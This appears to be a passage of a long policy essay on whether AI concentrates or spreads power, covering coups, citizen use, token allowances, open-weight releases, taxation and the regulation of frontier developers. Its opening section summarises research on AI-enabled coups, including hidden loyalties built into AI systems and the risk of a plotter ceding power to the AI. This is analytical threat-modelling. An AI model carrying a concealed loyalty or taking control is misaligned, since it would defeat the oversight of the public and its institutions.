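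*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection, because a leader no longer needs the consent of soldiers, officials and engineers once AI systems can do their work. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the person in charge. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others then adopt. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. Davidson also discusses how people stage coups without AI in an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

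History supports the first step, that rulers need cooperation and sometimes fail to get it. There is also some evidence that technology can reduce this need. Wingender argued that modern weapons let autocrats manage with fewer loyal men. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. The reduction was small, though, and the departments still needed people to make arrests.

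The rest of the argument is conjecture. Nobody has carried out a coup with AI in place of soldiers, and no government today could run an army or a ministry without people. The argument depends on how capable AI becomes and on whether anyone can build a loyalty into an AI system without inspectors finding it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* replies that someone who seizes power with AI has to rely on it completely and can't easily use people to keep it in check, so the plotter may end up handing power to the AI. This is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate, but everyone else would lose power whether the plotter or the AI ended up in control.

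Timing may matter more. A leader who wants to replace an army needs the current one to stand aside during the change, and its officers can see where the change is leading. That gives them a reason to resist early, while their cooperation still matters. They are less likely to resist if the change is gradual and each step has an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of recruits or a cut in the police budget. The Chinese departments bought software and then hired fewer people, without having to announce that they wanted fewer officers who might disobey.

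AI systems could also refuse orders, as soldiers do. But their behaviour depends heavily on whoever trains them, whereas a soldier's conscience doesn't come from the general. Copies of one model will also probably all react to an order in the same way, where soldiers might differ, so if the model is willing to obey, there may be no one to refuse.

### AI in the hands of citizens and opposition groups

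Weaker political actors use AI too. In 2024, journalists in Venezuela had computer-generated presenters read the news so that the authorities couldn't identify and arrest the reporters. In Pakistan, the party of Imran Khan, the imprisoned former prime minister, released speeches in an AI copy of his voice. AI helped both groups to be heard when a government was trying to silence them, but these examples don't show how much it affected what happened next.

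The closest thing to systematic evidence comes from an earlier technology, social media. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies which found that it helped protest movements in a wide range of countries. Like a chatbot, social media is cheap and reaches almost anyone with a phone. The surge in American civil rights suits also suggests that citizens will use AI against more powerful opponents when the rules give them somewhere to take a complaint. In China, by contrast, the police bought the AI, and protesters had no equivalent tool.

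AI's effect on citizens may depend on the institutions around it. A court has to accept a complaint from anyone who follows its rules, even if it dismisses most complaints later. Demonstrators have no similar guarantee that the state will consider their demands, and facial recognition makes demonstrations riskier to attend.

### Whether these contests share a pattern

In each of these contests, AI made one step much easier, and the result depended on a later step. Plaintiffs can write a complaint in minutes but still need a sound case. Security teams can find flaws in large numbers and then need people to repair them. Software that can pick a face out of a crowd is of little use to a government without cameras and police. This resembles Chen and Meng's argument that value shifts to whatever AI can't replicate.

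Stronger actors usually have more of what the later step requires, which suggests that AI will often favour them in contests. But only the Chinese study found a stronger side getting its way more often, and the AI it studied is nearly a decade old and of a different kind from frontier AI. In the federal courts, neither side has clearly gained. The evidence from cyber security and cryptography shows who had the knowledge first, but does not yet show who won because of it.

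No one has shown the weaker side winning more often, either. Eviction cases would be a better test than the federal ones because tenants don't choose to be in court, so an influx of new plaintiffs with weaker claims can't lower their win rate. But landlords might bring weaker cases once AI makes filing cheaper, so researchers would have to compare similar disputes from before and after AI came into use.

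## What governments and developers could do

Most proposals for spreading the gains from AI address only one of the four links between a tool and a gain, so a policy can achieve its aim and still leave the gap as wide as before. For example, a free AI subscription won't help a worker whose employer bans chatbots, nor will training help a farmer without electricity. Other proposals would limit what governments and AI developers can do with their power. Researchers have tested very few proposals of either kind.

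### Paying for access

Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, wants Congress to give every American a monthly allowance of tokens. The Treasury would negotiate bulk prices with certified AI providers, and people could use their tokens with any of these providers for legal help, translation or whatever else they needed. The money would come from a charge on large developers' revenue or from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidises broadband.

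An allowance of $5 a month for each of about 270 million American adults would cost about $16 billion a year. At the launch prices of summer 2026, $5 would buy one and a half jobs of 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens on GPT-5.6 Luna, but only a sixth of one on Claude Fable 5. Falling prices would soon make the allowance generous for ordinary work, but it would never buy much use of the newest model.

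In the closest thing to a trial of subsidized tokens, free use of GPT-4 left weaker businesses in Kenya worse off. Cheaper tokens also wouldn't remove the employer restrictions and lack of training that kept many Danish workers from using ChatGPT. Taking the money from the Universal Service Fund could even reduce access to AI, because households that lost their broadband couldn't use their tokens.

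The case for an allowance is stronger for someone like Maria, who reaches her free chatbot's usage limit in the middle of a dispute with her landlord. But her landlord would get the allowance too, and equal help improves the weaker side's chances only in some kinds of contest.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested "universal basic compute", which would give every citizen a monthly share of a future OpenAI model. Frazier objects that one company would control everyone's access. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has proposed an auction system to spread the benefits of advanced AI. In an ordinary auction the highest bidder wins, so small users would benefit only if the rules reserved some capacity for them or gave them a share of the proceeds.

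Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a narrower right. Anyone facing hostile government action, such as a regulatory case, would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in that case. This would cost far less than an allowance for everyone, and it would discourage officials from using a model they wouldn't want their opponent to have. The right wouldn't help Maria, whose opponents are a landlord and an insurer. Equal models also don't guarantee equal chances, since Americans who sue without a lawyer don't seem to win more often now that they have chatbots.

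### Public computing and open-weight models

Governments can also supply computing power. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation started a pilot programme that gives researchers computing time, data and models, and the European Union has opened some of its supercomputers to AI start-ups. Universities and small developers can then work without renting computing power from a competitor. But a $1 billion public centre would equal only about 0.15% of what the five largest American technology companies will probably spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Public computing is therefore better suited to running and inspecting existing models than to training competing ones.

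Open-weight models are free to the public, and their users don't depend on a developer's goodwill. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review from the International Center for Law and Economics, an American research organisation, cites a survey in which 89% of organisations that used AI had some open-source components in their AI systems. The share was higher among small and medium-sized firms. Those components include ordinary software as well as models, so the figure overstates how many firms run an open-weight model. The main objection to open-weight models is that anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

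### Wide access and misuse

Giving more people access to a model spreads its advantages more widely but makes it more likely that someone will use it to do harm. This conflict hardly matters for uses such as bookkeeping or tutoring. Developers can also release a model's harmless abilities and withhold the dangerous ones, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only if they keep the model on their own computers.

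In cyber security, the case for restricting access to a new model weakens with time. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and the defenders who get it first repair half of the remaining flaws each month. They repair 500 flaws in the first month of restricted release but only about 31 in the fifth, while shutting everyone else out does about as much harm in the fifth month as in the first. So even a sensible restriction should usually end within months. Slow repairs justify a longer restriction, but they are also a reason for governments to pay for repairs, especially in clinics and town halls with no security specialists.

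Amodei warns that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage in biology. No one can install a repair in every human body, so waiting six months may not make a release any safer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside Amodei's essay, recommends screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures reduce the danger no matter who has the model, even if they downloaded it from a country with different laws.

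The strongest argument for banning some open-weight releases is that dangerous abilities cannot be recalled once the weights are public. A ban by one country would do little about this. The best open-weight model is Chinese, and the best American one is nearly twice as far behind the frontier. If the United States banned only American releases, attackers would use the Chinese model, while governments and firms that refuse to run Chinese models would have no up-to-date open model. A ban could work if China joined it, or if American developers were well ahead in open models.

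The restricted releases of 2026 could also have been fairer without being less safe. A developer or government could publish the criteria for admission, set an end date and justify any extension, and reserve places for small organisations and for other countries. It could also publish the number and type of organisations admitted, which wouldn't identify targets for attackers as a list of names might. Reserving places for small organisations is harder to do safely, because they often have weak security and each extra place makes theft of the model's abilities more likely. Where that risk is too high, larger partners could use the model to check smaller organisations' software.

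### Training and help for small firms

Better management support seems to increase uptake of AI. Imas cites a survey in which 82% of employees whose leaders supported AI used it regularly, compared with 41% of those whose leaders didn't. Only a quarter of front-line staff had such support. But supportive leaders may be more common where AI is more useful. Imas also describes better evidence from a study of training in general. Diaz and colleagues (2025) looked at a carmaker, a restaurant chain and a retailer, and found that when a manager whose staff did a lot of training took over a team that had done little, the team's participation in training rose sharply within weeks.

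It is less clear that training makes people use AI well. In the trial at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who got GPT-4 and training did worse on the misleading brand problem than those who got GPT-4 alone. An experiment by Caplin and colleagues (2024), summarised in the ICLE review, suggests that courses might do better to teach people to judge their own ability. Participants classified people by age with AI's help, and the weakest gained most when they knew they were weak, because they then relied on the AI at the right times. Caplin and colleagues calculate that if everyone judged their own ability accurately, AI would narrow the performance gap nearly twice as much. It is unknown whether a course can teach this to a Kenyan shopkeeper, but a government could find out cheaply by offering places at random.

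Small firms have other reasons for not using AI. In an OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms in seven countries, also cited by ICLE, those without generative AI most often said it didn't suit their business (57%), they had legal or privacy concerns (54%) or they lacked the skills (50%). Clear guidance on privacy law would help with the legal and privacy concerns and cost very little.

Grants for installing AI can waste money. The 50-person firm in the earlier example would gain $100,000 from a tool that cost $500,000 to install. It would adopt the tool if it received a grant of a little over $400,000, but the country as a whole would be $400,000 poorer. Suppose the government instead spent $5 million once on a ready-made version that cost each firm $20,000 to install. A thousand such firms would then gain $80,000 each, or $80 million altogether. Officials might commission a tool nobody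 wants, so it would be wise to test it on a few dozen firms first.

The same reasoning favours paying for text and tests in languages such as Yoruba, since every developer could use them. South Korea's experience is encouraging, but nobody has run a trial.

### Competition law and easier switching

ICLE opposes forcing AI companies to share data or give rivals access to their systems. It argues that companies would invest less if rivals could use the results, and that start-ups would find it harder to get computing power and customers through deals with large companies. It also argues that additional data brings diminishing returns. ICLE wants governments to apply existing law on fraud, discrimination and defective products, and to invest in skills and infrastructure, an approach it calls "strategic forbearance".

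The case for intervention is that concentration among developers and their suppliers could let them keep much of the gain from AI, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model. Competition authorities could stop large companies from buying promising rivals, since *Competition in the age of AI* finds that such purchases are frequent. They could also make switching easier, for instance by requiring developers to let customers take their records and agents' instructions elsewhere. The OECD itself asks only for continued monitoring.

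ICLE's evidence is mainly about firms that use AI. Cai and colleagues (2025), for example, found more first-time founders and smaller founding teams after ChatGPT's release. This evidence is a good reason not to burden these firms with new rules, but it has little bearing on companies that sell chips or frontier models, markets in which ICLE accepts that concentration may last. Large developers would benefit if governments held back, while forced sharing would help their smaller rivals. ICLE publishes Truth on the Market, the blog that argued against predictions of an AI monopoly, so the two shouldn't count as independent support for the same view.

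It makes sense to start with remedies that are easy to reverse. A rule on moving records can be repealed, but data sharing can't be undone once a rival has trained a model on the data. Blocking the purchase of a start-up falls between the two, because the start-up may close without the money.

### Taxes and shared ownership

If AI shifts income from workers to owners, access to better chatbots won't shift it back. Amodei suggests starting with measures that slow job losses. Wage insurance would pay people who have to take a lower-paid job the difference between their old and new salaries, and tax incentives would reward employers for avoiding layoffs. If demand for human work fell permanently, governments could pay everyone a basic income from taxes on AI companies or capital gains. They could also set up universal capital accounts, which would give each person some investments. Axios' *Anthropic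 CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed a similar package.

The early measures protect people who already have jobs, but the clearest warning sign in American payroll data concerns people aged 22 to 25. A firm can stop hiring juniors without laying anyone off, so it would still collect the incentive for avoiding layoffs. Paying employers for each new junior they train would help young workers more directly, although some employers would have hired those people anyway.

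A tax on owners' income would raise more as their share of national income grew, which is when other people would need the money. If that share rose from a third to 70%, a 20% tax on it would raise 14% of national income instead of about 7%. Alaska has shared its oil wealth with residents through a yearly dividend since 1982, so shared ownership can survive many changes of government. But capital can move to countries that tax it less, and a country with no AI companies would have little to tax. Ethiopia would gain nothing from an American capital account unless Americans chose to share it.

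Shared ownership also needn't mean shared control, as Anthropic's share structure shows.

### Limits on governments

Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, and several of Amodei's proposals are meant to preserve some of that protection when machines do their work. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons at home, including in law enforcement. Abroad, the use of such weapons would have to be subject to courts and legislation as well as commanders, and a legal panel or the judiciary might hold an "off switch". Amodei also wants to stop government agencies from getting round privacy law by buying Americans' personal data from companies and analysing it in bulk.

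The evidence from China supports limiting surveillance before it is in place, because police purchases of facial recognition there seem to have weakened later unrest. Limits on purchases are also fairly easy to check. Beraja and colleagues traced the Chinese purchases through police departments' contracts, whereas a hidden instruction inside a weapon leaves no such record.

These limits would take some useful tools away from police, and some crimes would go unsolved. A more basic objection is that a leader who already commands obedient machines can ignore the law. This is a reason to pass the limits early, while enforcing them still depends on people who can refuse orders.

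### Oversight of AI developers

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but in November outlined a law to slow and supervise frontier development. Developers would have to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing and audits. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

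OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked on the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving that their safeguards work before each new step. Neither proposal is law. In September, the main developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

Voluntary oversight is weak because it lacks serious penalties. Karpf points out that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose such penalties. Anthropic's framework would add fines based on a company's global revenue, which would rise with repeated violations.

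A power to block models is itself dangerous because officials could use it to help friendly companies or punish critics. The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June came without a detailed explanation. Amodei would limit the power to the dangers of cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that makes the other dangers worse. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism. An independent court with technical advisers and a short deadline could provide some protection, but it would have to judge secret evidence about models that few people understand.

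### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Sacks argues that large developers can absorb the rules' fixed costs, but that the many firms that customise small models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, and one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%.

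Anthropic's June framework would address much of this by covering only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if their developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The company earning $100 million would be exempt unless it spent over $1 billion on research. For a company earning $500 million, the same $20 million cost would be 4% of revenue, which might persuade some firms to stay just below the threshold.

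The company-size test matters more than the computing-power test. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Many start-ups can raise that much. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's complaint that Anthropic's later draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That criticism would be fair if a law tested only computing power, but weak if it also tested company size.

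Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for small companies that aren't at the frontier. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify. Governments deciding whether to exempt small developers therefore have to choose between protecting competition and addressing that risk.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different suspicion, that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on who has to slow down. Suppose the leader finishes a model on 1 January and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 April, and the law makes developers wait 75 days before using a new model in their research.

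| Who has to wait | Leader can start | Rival can start | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 January | 1 April | 90 days |
| Both | 17 March | 15 June | 90 days |
| Only the first to reach a new level | 17 March | 1 April | 15 days |

Requiring every developer to wait slows progress but doesn't change who is ahead, except that developers outside the law's reach can catch up. If only the leader has to wait, being first becomes less of an advantage. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is closer to a wait for the leader alone, because no rival has promised to match it. Still, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the November announcement, as Parekh noted in *AI* (2026). Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much, though share prices can move for many reasons.

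Safety advocates accuse Anthropic of asking for too little. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

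Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted to see in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The two complaints are compatible, because a law with a lot of paperwork and a very high bar for blocking a model would burden newcomers without restraining the leaders.

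Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily and stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". Liability suits small firms better than fixed compliance costs do, because a firm that harms nobody pays little. In the European Union, strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies to software from 9 December 2026.

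Liability has limits, because no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and victims need the money and evidence to sue. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports passages in which Amodei favors both regulation and liability, with states free to set stricter rules in most areas. A company seeking protection would normally want a single weak national standard and immunity for following the rules, and Amodei's position gives up both. Sacks has interests too, since investors in start-ups gain from lighter regulation.

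### International arrangements

Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips, chip-making equipment and the benefits of AI among its members and denies the equipment to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression. He also supports safety talks with China. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

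A coalition would spread power among its members and widen their lead over everyone else. It might also push excluded countries toward its rivals, as happened when DeepSeek found users in places that American services didn't reach. The best argument for forming one anyway is Hariri and Wingender's finding that autocracies with advanced weapons were less likely to become democracies. That evidence concerns tools of repression, so it supports withholding surveillance systems and autonomous weapons, but not a clinic's medical chatbot. Because the same chips can run all of these, chip controls will always block some harmless uses.

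### Which policies depend on the answer

Better statistics, clear rules for restricted releases, help with software repairs and limits on domestic surveillance are worth having whether AI concentrates power or spreads it. They have relatively small downsides if AI spreads power, and they may be much harder to introduce later if it concentrates power. The larger policies in the table are more likely to be worthwhile under some conditions than others.

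| Policy | Makes most sense if | Makes least sense if |
|---|---|---|
| Token allowance for everyone | Price keeps people from AI that would help them | Poor judgement or employers' rules are the main obstacle |
| Forced data sharing | Leading developers' advantages compound | Rivals keep matching new models within months |
| Basic income or capital accounts | Owners' share of income rises a lot | Wages keep pace with output |
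| Limits on open-weight models | Defenders can't repair the danger and other countries join in | Repairs are quick or other countries keep releasing models |
| A wait before AI-assisted research | AI greatly speeds up its own improvement | A shortage of chips limits progress anyway |

Governments could pass a law now that takes effect only if a forecast comes true. For example, a basic income could start if workers' share of national income fell below 45% for three years. Politicians would argue over the threshold and might repeal the law before it applied, but passing it early would let workers negotiate while employers still need them.
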